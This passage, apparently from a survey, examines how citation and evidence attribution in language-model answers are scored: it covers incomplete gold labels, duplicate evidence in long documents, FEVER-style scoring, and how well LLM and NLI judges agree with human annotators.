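| Llama 2 | 45% | 28% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 | 34% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| Mistral | 19% | 7% | 8% |

By this estimate, set size accounts for about 16 of the 22 points in GPT-4's result, about half the gap with GPT-3.5 as the annotator, and all of it with Mistral. The estimate assumes that every claim has the average number of passages and that each passage's result is independent of the others. If some explanations are accurate throughout and others are poor throughout, adding passages would lower the share less than estimated, and worse citations would account for more of the gap.

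The 0.6 threshold also affects what the percentages mean. Suppose the writer put one citation in a passage. If the annotator restores that citation and adds one more, F1 is 0.67 and the passage passes. If the annotator adds two, F1 is 0.50 and the passage fails, even though the annotator restored the writer's citation. GPT-4 had a recall of about 0.95 and a precision of 0.50 to 0.56 when it checked every passage, so many of the failures were probably of this kind. If a passage passed whenever its original citation was restored, the shares would be roughly 88% and 77% under the same independence assumption. The claim that only 31% of GPT-4's explanations attribute their sources accurately therefore depends heavily on counting every extra citation as one the writer left out.

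The writing prompt added to the difficulty of large sets. It required models to use every passage they had selected and to cite no more than one per sentence, so even a marginal passage needed its own sentence. A deployed system could leave that passage out. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can use everything it selected, which is harder than writing a well-cited explanation.

### Newer comparisons

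In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) compared evidence selections on a much larger scale, using their PrimeFacts dataset of 13,106 PolitiFact articles. They treated the sentences in which journalists linked to a listed source as human-selected evidence. They also had language models read each article and write self-contained statements of its key evidence. The models could write no more statements than the journalist had links, which removes the main difference in set size. On average, only about 25% of the source references in the models' selections overlapped with the journalists' linked evidence.

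The models' selections were nevertheless more useful for deciding whether a claim was true. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 0.68 on true-or-false verdicts with the linked sentences as written, 0.74 with those sentences rewritten by a model to make sense out of context, and 0.81 with evidence that models had chosen freely. Comparing the last two scores is the most informative, because a model had reworded the evidence in both cases.

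The comparison still doesn't isolate the choice of evidence. The models saw the claim while extracting statements, and Sahitaj and colleagues note that those statements may repeat its wording. Journalists also use links to show where a fact came from, and they may not link the sentence that decides the verdict. A model reading the whole article can select the journalist's own reasoning, which probably points more clearly to the verdict, even though the researchers removed sentences that stated it.

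Their automatic check on the rewritten statements also has a gap, because it tests whether the new statement entails the original sentence, the reverse of the usual test for support. If the original says that a rate doubled in 2016 and the rewrite says that the unemployment rate in Ohio doubled in 2016, the rewrite could pass even if the article was about Texas. But two annotators looked at 200 statements by the strongest model and found no factual inconsistencies.

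In both PolitiHop and PrimeFacts, the models chose from an article in which a journalist had already gathered the evidence. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models search the web for evidence. The study used 1,268 health posts from X that had received Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and other users rate. Models wrote new notes, either from the sources the original contributor had cited or from sources they found themselves. The researchers limited the models to the same number of sources and the same time period as the contributor.

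An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, checked whether the evidence was relevant and, if it was, whether the note represented it correctly. The table gives the results for notes that GPT-4.1 also wrote. The last column is the share that passed both checks divided by the share that passed the first.

| Users' rating of the original note | Evidence selected by | Evidence relevant | Relevant and note correct | Correct when relevant |
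|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Contributor | 89.3% | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| Helpful | GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 98.2% |
| Not helpful | Contributor | 71.5% | 69.6% | 97.4% |
| Not helpful | GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 90.9% | 97.6% |

Model-selected evidence led to more correct notes, but only because it was relevant more often. When the evidence was relevant, GPT-4.1 represented it correctly about 98% of the time, whether people or models had chosen it. This comparison is a better test than the GPT-4 one in PolitiHop because it keeps the amount of evidence equal and separates the quality of the evidence from the accuracy of the writing. Small models didn't always benefit. For posts whose original notes users had rated helpful, Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct notes fell from 68.0% to 60.4% when it used evidence it had chosen itself.

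The contributors were volunteers, and for half the posts, their evidence came from notes that users had rated unhelpful. GPT-4.1 was also judging its own notes, but when it compared the contributors' sources with those chosen by another model, o3, it preferred o3's in 66% of cases and the contributors' in 22%. In cases where the human evidence was better, Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes missed the central claim or chose a weaker source. For one post about a study of mRNA vaccines and excess deaths, the contributor cited the original journal article, while the model cited a press release.

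How the system searches matters at least as much as who makes the final choice. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), language models judging biomedical claims averaged 0.648 with the benchmark's gold evidence, 0.343 with text retrieved from the medical paper database PubMed, and 0.331 with no evidence. Wu and colleagues' system ran several different searches for each post and had a model pick the most useful results, rather than only retrieving the closest text. Without that model's selection, the share of o3's notes that passed every check, including one for helpfulness, fell from 81% to 72%.

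## When the human labels list only some of the valid evidence

A model can lose points for citing different evidence than the annotators marked, even when its evidence is just as good. Suppose a report gives a figure in a chart on page 7 and repeats it in a sentence on page 34, and annotators marked only the chart. A model that cites only the sentence scores 0 on both precision and recall. A model that cites both has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

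GPT-4.1 got an F1 of 0.67 on a question in MMDocRAG, a benchmark where models answer questions about long documents and cite passages from a list of candidates, some of which are images. The only candidate labeled correct was an image of a table comparing two older language models, BERT and SenseBERT. A text passage on the list gives the same overall scores as the table. GPT-4.1 cited both, so half its citations counted as wrong. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues counted the text passage as correct too, and the F1 rose to 1.00.

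### Fact units and equivalent evidence sets

Yuan and colleagues begin with the facts an answer requires, which they call fact units. A question about one figure has one fact unit, and a question about a ratio has two, the numerator and the denominator. They leave out questions about a whole document, such as how many line plots it contains, because the answer isn't in any particular place.

An instance is any place that establishes a fact unit by itself, and a copy is an instance outside the gold labels. A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing. A loose copy supports the same conclusion with a different precision or scope, such as "about a third" for 33%. Passages that establish the fact only when combined are not copies, nor are pointers such as "see page 16".

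The equivalent evidence set of a fact unit contains its labelled instances and all their strict copies. For example, one question asks for the highest reported percentage of voters who thought a campaign had been dirtier than earlier ones. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The gold labels include only the chart on page 7, but the equivalent evidence set contains all four instances, and any one of them is enough.

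### Finding and checking the copies

The study covers 200 questions from MMDocRAG and 220 from MMLongBench-Doc, whose labels list which pages of a long PDF contain the evidence. Claude, an LLM, did all the study's labelling, following a written protocol. For MMLongBench-Doc, it searched each document for the relevant words and numbers, read the text around them, and looked at page images when necessary. For MMDocRAG, it checked all 15 candidates for each question.

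In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5% of the 154 usable questions had a strict copy of a required fact. In MMDocRAG, 28.1% of 196 questions did, probably because a search tool had already picked the candidates for relevance. Including loose copies raises the rates to 22.7% for MMLongBench-Doc and 41.8% for MMDocRAG. Copies were found for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, which often repeat a number in several statements, but for only 1 of 24 questions about tutorial slides.

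Two people relabelled 60 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.93) and confirmed strict copies in 28 of the 30 questions where Claude had found them. But they both found copies in 4 of the 30 questions where Claude had found none. Correcting for these errors gives rates of 30–33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34–36% for MMDocRAG.

This correction is very rough because it relies on two misses in 15 questions for each benchmark. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 4% to 38%, which would put the share of MMLongBench-Doc questions with copies between about 22% and 50%. The researchers developed the protocol on an earlier sample of 60 questions, which had a rate of 43%, and they couldn't explain why it was so much higher.

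The labels also listed the wrong pages for 12 of the 220 MMLongBench-Doc questions, sometimes because they used the page number printed on the page instead of its position in the PDF. These mistakes affected search tools' scores more than copies did. Counting copies as correct raised the share of questions where the top-ranked page held the required evidence by 13 to 24 points on the 46 questions with a copy on another page, but by only 3 to 5 points over all 208 usable questions. Fixing the wrong page labels added another 5 to 10 points.

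### Rescoring 91 systems

Yuan and colleagues also rescored the published MMDocRAG outputs of 91 systems. One correction counts copies as correct when calculating precision. A second also credits recall for a labelled passage that the system didn't cite if the system's citations cover the same facts.

The second correction matters because labelled passages often repeat each other. Suppose a chart, a sentence and a table all contain the same fact, but only the chart and the sentence are labelled. System X cites only the chart, and system Y cites all three.

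| Scoring rule | F1 of X | F1 of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Copies count in precision | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Copies count in precision and recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Y scores higher than X under the original rule, although X's single citation is enough evidence. Labelled passages repeat each other in 46% of the MMDocRAG questions, so a system that keeps citing after it has enough evidence will often gain recall. Citing an unlabelled copy lowers its precision, but in this example the gain in recall is larger. Correcting only precision would increase Y's advantage.

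The first correction raised the average F1 from 0.533 to 0.552 and hardly changed the ranking. The second raised the average to 0.601. Among the 65 systems that originally scored at least 0.5, it reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs, and individual systems moved much further.

| System | Original F1 | Original rank | Corrected F1 | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with images | 0.736 | 1 | 0.790 | 1 |
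| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with images | 0.646 | 9 | 0.697 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with images | 0.645 | 10 | 0.695 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained for the benchmark | 0.629 | 20 | 0.765 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 30 | 0.708 | 9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini cited about five passages per question, while the Qwen2.5 models trained for the benchmark cited two or fewer. These models are all old, so the table is useful for understanding the scoring rule, not for choosing a model.

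The 11.4% figure can't be attributed to missing labels alone. The second correction also gives X full recall in the example above, where the problem is that the labels require two passages for one fact. In addition, about 41% of the reversed pairs had original scores less than 0.01 apart. But the rate was higher among the best systems, at 18.4% for the 34 that originally scored above 0.6.

Only 11.4% of the citations that the original rule counted as wrong were strict copies (the reversal rate is also 11.4%, by coincidence), or 19.1% including loose copies. Of the labelled passages that systems failed to cite, 31% were items such as table captions and slide titles that stated no required fact. Systems lose recall for leaving these out, and neither correction addresses this.

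These results depend on Claude's labels. On the 30 MMDocRAG questions that people reviewed, when Claude decided that a passage stated a particular fact, both reviewers agreed 74% of the time. Claude also found 87% of the cases where both reviewers decided that a passage stated a particular fact. Using the reviewers' labels for those questions lowered the reversal rate to about 10%. The labels for the other 170 questions have not been reviewed, and correcting them could change the rate further.

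### Removing the labelled evidence

Copies also interfere with removal tests, which delete a passage and check whether the model's output changes. If a copy remains, the model can get the same answer from the copy, so the deleted passage seems to have made no difference.

Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages from a document, always including the labelled page and a page with a copy of the evidence. They then covered either the labelled evidence or every instance of it they had found. The table includes only questions that the model answered correctly with nothing covered.

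| Model | Correct answers | Still correct without the labelled evidence | Still correct without any known instance | Correct in the first test but not the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

A test that removed only the labelled evidence would therefore miss the model's dependence on the fact for 41–56% of the correct answers. Covering an equal area of random text changed 4–10% of answers, so the loss of context alone doesn't explain the result.

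Even the second test can't show which instance the model used. If the model still answers 92% when either the chart or the sentence is removed, but not when both are, it may have used the chart, the sentence, or both. A citation to the chart could therefore be faithful and still fail a test that removes only the chart.

There were only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers chose inputs they knew contained a copy. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 also failed a check the researchers had set in advance. For facts with no known copy, no more than 20% of answers should have survived once the evidence was covered, but 20.4% did for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1. In most of these cases the fact was still somewhere on the pages, for instance in a picture. Missed copies like these would make the 41–56% range too low.

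ContextCite, which scores passages by deleting many random combinations of them, has a related problem. When a copy of the labelled block was present, the block received about a third of its usual score. All the instances together received about the usual score for a single block, so ContextCite had split the score among them.

A removal test can avoid this error if it also finds and removes the copies. The researchers' automatic detector found 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it flagged had one. For the three models with this comparison, covering what the detector found closed 78% of the gap between covering the labelled evidence and covering every known instance. A cruder rule that covered every block containing a key word or number lowered survival at least as much, but it covered three times the area and disturbed more answers unrelated to copies.

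### Accepting any complete set of evidence

One remedy is to record the alternatives when the labels are first made. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) did this for *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Annotators could record several sets of sentences for a claim, each sufficient to support or refute it. A system's answer earns a point if:

- its verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) is right, and
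- for a supported or refuted claim, its selected sentences include every sentence in at least one of the recorded sets.

The FEVER score is the share of claims that earn the point.

Extra sentences don't affect the score. This avoids penalising valid evidence that nobody recorded, but it also lets systems submit a lot of irrelevant text. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, the 2018 report on a competition using the dataset, gives an example. University College London's system came second with a FEVER score of 62.5%, although 78% of the sentences it selected weren't in the labels. The Papelo system had the best evidence F1 and a precision of 92%, but came fourth with a FEVER score of 57.4%. Papelo's verdicts were also less accurate, so the scoring rule doesn't account for the whole gap.

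*FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset that adds tables, also leaves precision out of its main score because its evidence labels are unlikely to be complete.

The recorded evidence sets in *FEVER* are not complete either. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for evidence on 1% of the data. The regular annotators had found 72% of what the experts found. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", the expert added 34 sentences, most of them from lists of films. The researchers also examined 961 claims on which their system had been marked wrong for its verdict or its evidence. For 22% of these claims, the system had found valid evidence that was missing from the recorded sets.

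Labeling all the valid evidence takes a lot of time. At the suggested limit of two to three minutes per claim, one ordinary pass over the dataset would take up to 6,000 to 9,000 hours, and the expert search took longer per claim.

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) automates the search for alternative evidence. The method splits a collection of documents into individual facts, uses text similarity to find possible matches, and has an LLM decide which ones are equivalent. It then generates questions whose gold labels include all the matching passages. In financial filings, 63.2% of facts also appeared in another passage, compared with 1.4% in a sample of Wikipedia. Labels that might be adequate for Wikipedia can therefore be badly incomplete for financial filings.

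This takes much less human time, but the labels include any mistakes the LLM makes about which facts are equivalent. The researchers had people check 480 decisions, but those came from two other steps in the method. Missing labels don't explain all the poor results on repetitive documents. Even when the labels included the alternatives, a strong search tool found all the necessary evidence for only 5.0% of legal questions that required four facts, compared with 66.4% on Wikipedia.

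### Judging unlabelled evidence afterwards

Another remedy is to have people judge any evidence that systems submit but the labels don't cover. The organisers of the FEVER competition did this with help from the competing teams. They collected 1,003 judgments on 618 claims and found 308 new sets of evidence for claims that already had a supported or refuted label, as well as 87 claims labelled "not enough information" that could be supported or refuted. Missing evidence had therefore made some of the expected verdicts wrong, so a system could lose points for a correct verdict.

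Those 618 claims were a small share of the 18,846 for which at least one system had failed to earn the point. The organisers favoured claims that many systems had got wrong and evidence from high-scoring systems, so they were less likely to judge good evidence that only a low-scoring system had found.

The results in *One Fact, Many Places* suggest that counting how many systems cite each unlabelled passage is an easy way to choose which to judge first. Passages cited by at least half the systems were valid evidence 30% of the time, compared with 0.4% for those cited by fewer than a quarter. But judging only the widely cited passages would miss valid evidence that one unusual system found.

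Researchers who evaluate search engines have long used a similar method called pooling. They combine the documents that several systems return, judge that pool, and treat everything else as irrelevant. A system added later can lose points for finding relevant documents that nobody judged. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) simulated this by leaving out the documents that only one family of systems had found. Leaving them out put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order across three datasets but caused no errors on a fourth, where the systems' results overlapped more.

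When an LLM judged the new documents each time a system joined, all 19 errors disappeared. This was almost guaranteed, because it restored the judgments that the simulation had removed, so it doesn't show that the LLM's judgments were right. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that LLMs labeled too many documents relevant. Their judgments were good enough to compare systems on scores that depend on how high the relevant documents rank, but not on precision or recall in the top ten.

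Annotators also have to keep judging new evidence as it arrives, and each addition to the labels can change the scores of older systems. Researchers then have to state which version of the labels they used when they publish results.

### Accepting alternative citations

In tests that ask a system to restore a missing citation in a scientific paper, the gold label is normally the one paper that the author cited. In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) tried to make that label complete by choosing only passages with a single possible answer. They first examined 50 excerpts from each of four existing datasets and judged only 21% of the excerpts to be reasonable tests. The rest could refer to several papers, didn't clearly refer to any supporting evidence, or gave the answer away by naming the cited paper's author or title.

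Their own benchmark has 130 excerpts that graduate students selected by hand. Selecting by hand is laborious and excludes ambiguous citations, which made up more than a third of the excerpts in the older datasets. People recovered only about 70% of the citations, but they had at most two minutes per excerpt. When a second group tried the same excerpts, at least one of the two people was right in 93% of cases, so most individual failures don't mean that the excerpt lacked a clear answer.

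Choi and colleagues asked at least two people to judge the papers that their system, CiteGuard, suggested for excerpts from CiteME. The researchers then scored each version of the system against all the papers that people had accepted.

| Model used in CiteGuard | First suggestion matches the author's citation | First suggestion matches a paper that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% | 71.6% |
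| Kimi-K2 | 59.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 | 53.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2% | 48.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's lead of more than eight points over Kimi-K2 disappears. The gains are surprisingly large for a benchmark whose makers selected excerpts with only one right answer. Either that selection missed many ambiguous cases, or the people judging the alternatives were too lenient.

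The annotators may have been lenient. Choi and colleagues define an acceptable alternative as one that provides "equivalent or stronger evidence", but they asked annotators to select every paper that would be suitable as a citation, which is a looser standard. The annotators agreed with each other 72.7% of the time, not corrected for chance.

Whether an alternative is valid also depends on what the citation is for. In one excerpt, the author cites a 1988 paper on autonomous driving for behavioural cloning, a method of training a system to imitate recorded actions. CiteGuard suggested a general paper on the method, and people accepted both papers. In another excerpt, the citation follows the name of a dataset, OxfordPets. The original reference is *Cats and dogs*, and CiteGuard suggested an earlier paper, *The truth about cats and dogs*. The researchers present this as a useful alternative,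 but a reader who wants to know where the dataset came from needs the paper that introduced it. The researchers recognise this problem in a different excerpt, which cites a particular language model and has no appropriate alternative.

Running CiteGuard with DeepSeek-R1 costs about half a cent per citation, so the main expense is paying people to judge its suggestions. They judge only the papers that the tested systems suggested, so a new system that finds a different valid paper would lose points until someone reviewed that paper.

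*ATTRICITE*, a September 2026 paper whose team includes all four CiteGuard authors, returns to scoring against the single paper cited in the original text and leaves alternatives to a later stage of evaluation. This makes scoring automatic, which the researchers needed because they also used a match as the reward for training their model. The best system on their benchmark, Gemma 4 31B, matched the original citation 72.0% of the time. Some of the remaining 28% may be valid citations, and training with this reward would teach a model to avoid them.

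## How far automatic judges can replace human labels

Automatic judges make it practical to check every citation, but their mistakes affect the score. An NLI model compares one passage with one sentence and returns only a label. Xing and colleagues tested two NLI models. One returns "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and the other, TRUE, which ALCE also uses, returns 1 or 0.

Neither model receives the rest of the answer, so a pronoun can cause either one to wrongly reject or accept a passage. Given "It establishes the concept of inertia", a model may reject a passage that supports the claim because nothing identifies "it", or accept one that doesn't by treating "it" as the passage's subject.

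An LLM judge can avoid this problem if its prompt includes the whole answer. Xing and colleagues used such a prompt, and their judge returned the sentences that should cite the passage. An LLM judge that receives one sentence at a time has the same problem as an NLI model.

### Early comparisons with people

In 2023, Gao and colleagues checked ALCE's NLI model against human annotators. It matched their decisions 85.1% of the time for citation recall (kappa 0.70) and 77.6% for citation precision (kappa 0.53). Agreement on precision was lower mainly because of false alarms, as annotators agreed with only 66.1% of the model's decisions to mark a citation irrelevant. The scoring rules contributed to this by letting annotators give credit for partial support, which the NLI model couldn't do.

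Human and automatic judgments agreed much more closely on average scores than on individual decisions. On factual questions, the citation recall of ChatGPT's answers was 74.7% by human labels and 75.3% by ALCE's automatic judge, so the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. They no longer did when the researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. The automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6, so nearly half of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that the judge had overrated. This can happen whenever developers train or tune a system against an automatic judge.

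Xing and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with people more than NLI models did when restoring hidden citations. But their agreement measure is lenient. It pools the five human annotators' choices, then gives the same label to every sentence where the model had not put the citation. Suppose the model had put the citation in sentence 9, the judge picks 7 and 9, and the pooled human answer is 5 and 9. These sets share one of three sentences, so their Jaccard distance is 0.67. After relabeling, 5 and 7 count as the same answer, and the distance falls to zero.

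The measure therefore shows whether the judge and at least one of the five people found the original citation, but not whether they would add the same new ones. Researchers scored both kinds of judge this way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the agreement figures.

Here too, a judge can come close to the human scores on average without being reliable on individual items. GPT-4 agreed with people most on individual items, but the small model Gemma came about as close to the human F1 scores across the six sets of explanations (0.05 away on average, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4). GPT-3.5 was far too generous, giving one set 0.83 where people gave it 0.63.

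### CiteEval and the rest of the context

*CiteEval* (2025) objects more broadly to judging a sentence against its cited passage alone. If a film script supports a sentence about inertia, the citation gets full credit, even if the system also retrieved a physics textbook that it should have cited instead. A citation that supports half a sentence gets no credit under strict recall, even if no retrieved passage supports more of it. Some sentences don't come from the passages at all, so penalising them for missing citations makes little sense.

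Before annotators edit and rate any citations, they therefore assign each sentence to one of four contexts.

| Context | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 87.0% | A fact that one of the passages states |
| The answer itself | 9.3% | A calorie count calculated from earlier sentences |
| Parametric memory | 3.1% | The formula for phenol, when the passages give only its molar mass |
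| The user's question | 0.6% | An opening sentence that restates the question |

Only sentences in the first group get a rating, from 1 (no support, or misleading support) to 5 (full support with nothing missing or unnecessary). Redundant citations and weak sources lower the rating, but less than missing evidence does. Three people annotated each answer, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.98 for the contexts and 0.77 for the ratings. The most common rating was 5, given to 62.0% of sentences, and 10.3% got a 1.

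Excluding the parametric sentences is a serious drawback because the guidelines put "unsupported facts" in that group, so an invented sentence doesn't change the average citation rating. The same sentence would lower recall in Liu and colleagues' scheme. The context labels also don't measure reliance. Annotators assign a sentence to parametric memory only if its content can't be found in or inferred from the other contexts, so a fact already stored in the model's parameters counts as retrieved if it also appears in a passage.

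The CiteBench benchmark has human ratings for 1,200 answers from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. In the automatic metric, GPT-4o assigns the contexts with the citations removed, so they can't influence its choice. It then proposes edits and rates the citations. A second method predicts the rating from the edits, using weights fitted to human ratings of 200 answers. The final score combines the two ratings.

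The table shows how strongly each metric's scores correlated with human ratings of whole answers in the other 1,000. In the last column, sentences without citations don't count. LQAC is an earlier support-based scheme that uses GPT-4o instead of an NLI model.

| Metric | All sentences that need a citation | Only sentences that have one |
|---|---|---|
| NLI-based recall | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| NLI-based F1 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
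| LQAC recall | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| LQAC F1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| CiteEval's metric | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The human ratings cover redundancy and source quality as well as support. An NLI model doesn't assess those two qualities, while CiteEval's prompt includes the rating guidelines that people used, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.67 doesn't mean that NLI models can't recognise support. LQAC's recall closes about two-thirds of the gap without those guidelines, although it also treats sentences that need no citation differently. However, LQAC's F1 does worse than the NLI-based F1, so using a stronger model doesn't make up for a precision rule that differs from how people judge citations.

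The lower correlations in the last column suggest that some of the 0.67 comes from noticing missing citations, which is easy. Judging the quality of existing citations is harder, and a correlation of 0.50 still leaves a lot of disagreement with people.

### TREC 2024

The largest direct comparison tests only whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's human assessors on nearly 11,000 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and its first cited passage. The pairs came from 45 systems' answers to 36 requests. GPT-4o was given only the sentence and the passage, and labelled each pair "full support", "partial support" or "no support".

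For 22 requests, assessors labeled from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time. For the other 14, they could see GPT-4o's label while deciding, and agreement was 72%. Kappas estimated from the label totals are about 0.33 and 0.57. The higher agreement in the second group doesn't independently confirm the judge's labels, because people tend to keep a label that looks reasonable.

These are the labels from the 22 requests that assessors judged from scratch.

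| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

With TREC's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average citation scored 0.53 from human judges and 0.64 from GPT-4o. They agreed much more closely on how the systems ranked. Kendall's tau, which compares how two lists order each pair of items, was above 0.79, so they ordered roughly nine pairs in ten the same way. GPT-4o was therefore a reasonable substitute for human judges in identifying the better systems, but a poor one for estimating how often citations support their claims.

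It is also unclear how often the assessors were right. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. For the requests judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Assessors sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or chose "partial support" for a passage that was only on the same topic.

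Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The recheck is weaker evidence than that conclusion needs, because it relied on one person and skipped the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had agreed, where both could have been wrong. That person was also unusually lenient, choosing "full support" for half of the disputed pairs. A second LLM, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors, but this is only weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because language models may make the same mistakes.

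### Research reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined the judge for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that write cited reports on computer science. Fifteen researchers assessed 80 claims using the same excerpts as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation supported its claim.

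In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. These cases made up about 26% of all claims, while the judge was stricter than the researcher on about 5%. The judge's estimate of the share of fully supported claims must therefore have been about 22 points higher than the researchers'. With only 80 claims, the 69% agreement rate could easily be off by ten points, but such a strong tendency for the judge to be more lenient is unlikely to be due to chance.

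Many of the disagreements involved Elicit, a commercial research tool whose claims confused the researchers. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% and 81%. Some apparent judge errors therefore come from unclear writing that people and models interpret differently.

Expertise may also affect how often people agree with the judge. In an earlier round, experts compared reports on their citations. They agreed with the judge on citation recall 63% of the time when the questions were near their field, and 53% when they had written the questions themselves. Hwang and colleagues suggest that specialists expect more support for a claim. However, the samples had only 60 and 75 comparisons, and the experts and the judge had picked different claims to check.

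### Newer judges

Several 2026 studies report much better agreement. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether verbatim quotes supported clinical claims. On 70 pairs, its kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. The judge was stricter than the annotators in all 14 of its disagreements with them, the reverse of what Hwang and colleagues found.

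*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast judge whether sources support claims. The models agreed with one annotator on 90–95% of claims and with a second, who judged a different sample, on 80–90%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about claims that overstate their source. Grok tended to be too lenient.

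These judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Better models explain only part of the improvement over TREC's 56%, because a short quote is easier to check than a long passage and two labels leave less room for disagreement than three. Even a weak judge can do well when the categories are clear enough. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small model that was old by then, reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority of three annotators on five tasks that classify citation failures.

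Evidence from long reports is less encouraging. Hwang and colleagues reran their benchmark with other judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared the scores with experts' preferences between reports. Citation recall matched those preferences 40–44% of the time, whichever judge they used. The experts weighed much more than citations, so this doesn't show whether a newer judge would improve on the 69%. The obvious test would be to rerun the TREC 2024 labels or those 80 claims with a current model, but nobody seems to have done that.

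### Judges and their own model family

A judge might also rate text from its own model family too generously. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges favoured answers from their own family about as much as they favoured their own answers, but the family figure includes their own answers, so it doesn't show that they favour other models in the family.

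By contrast, *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own family when grading responses for child safety. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints selected from a shared list, including their own selections, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection, but returned when the researchers labelled it as the judge's own, even falsely.

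*Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses that a judge can also score answers from its own model family higher because they are better. Comparing the judge's scores with people's scores for the same answers helps separate favouritism from real differences in quality. Xing and colleagues' results allow this comparison for citations and show little favouritism. GPT-4 scored its own explanations 0.06 higher than people did in one condition and 0.12 lower in the other. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored GPT-4's explanations above their own. These are only three models, all of them old, so the question remains open for current citation judges.

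### Correcting a score for judge error

Suppose 60% of an answer's sentences are fully supported. The judge accepts 95% of the supported sentences (its sensitivity) and rejects 75% of the unsupported ones (its specificity), so it wrongly accepts the other 25%. The reported share of supported sentences is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.67.

The size and direction of the error depend on the system. With this judge, a system whose true share of supported sentences is 40% scores 53%, and one at 80% scores 81%, so a real gap of 40 points appears as 28. Above a true share of about 83%, the judge understates support because it rejects more supported sentences by mistake than it accepts unsupported ones.

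Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

True share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.67 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.42/0.70 = 0.60.

Researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its labels with human labels on a calibration set. The formula assumes that the human labels are correct, that each verdict is a yes or a no, and that the judge does better than chance, so that the denominator is above zero. It also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set and on the text being scored, but the share of supported sentences can differ.

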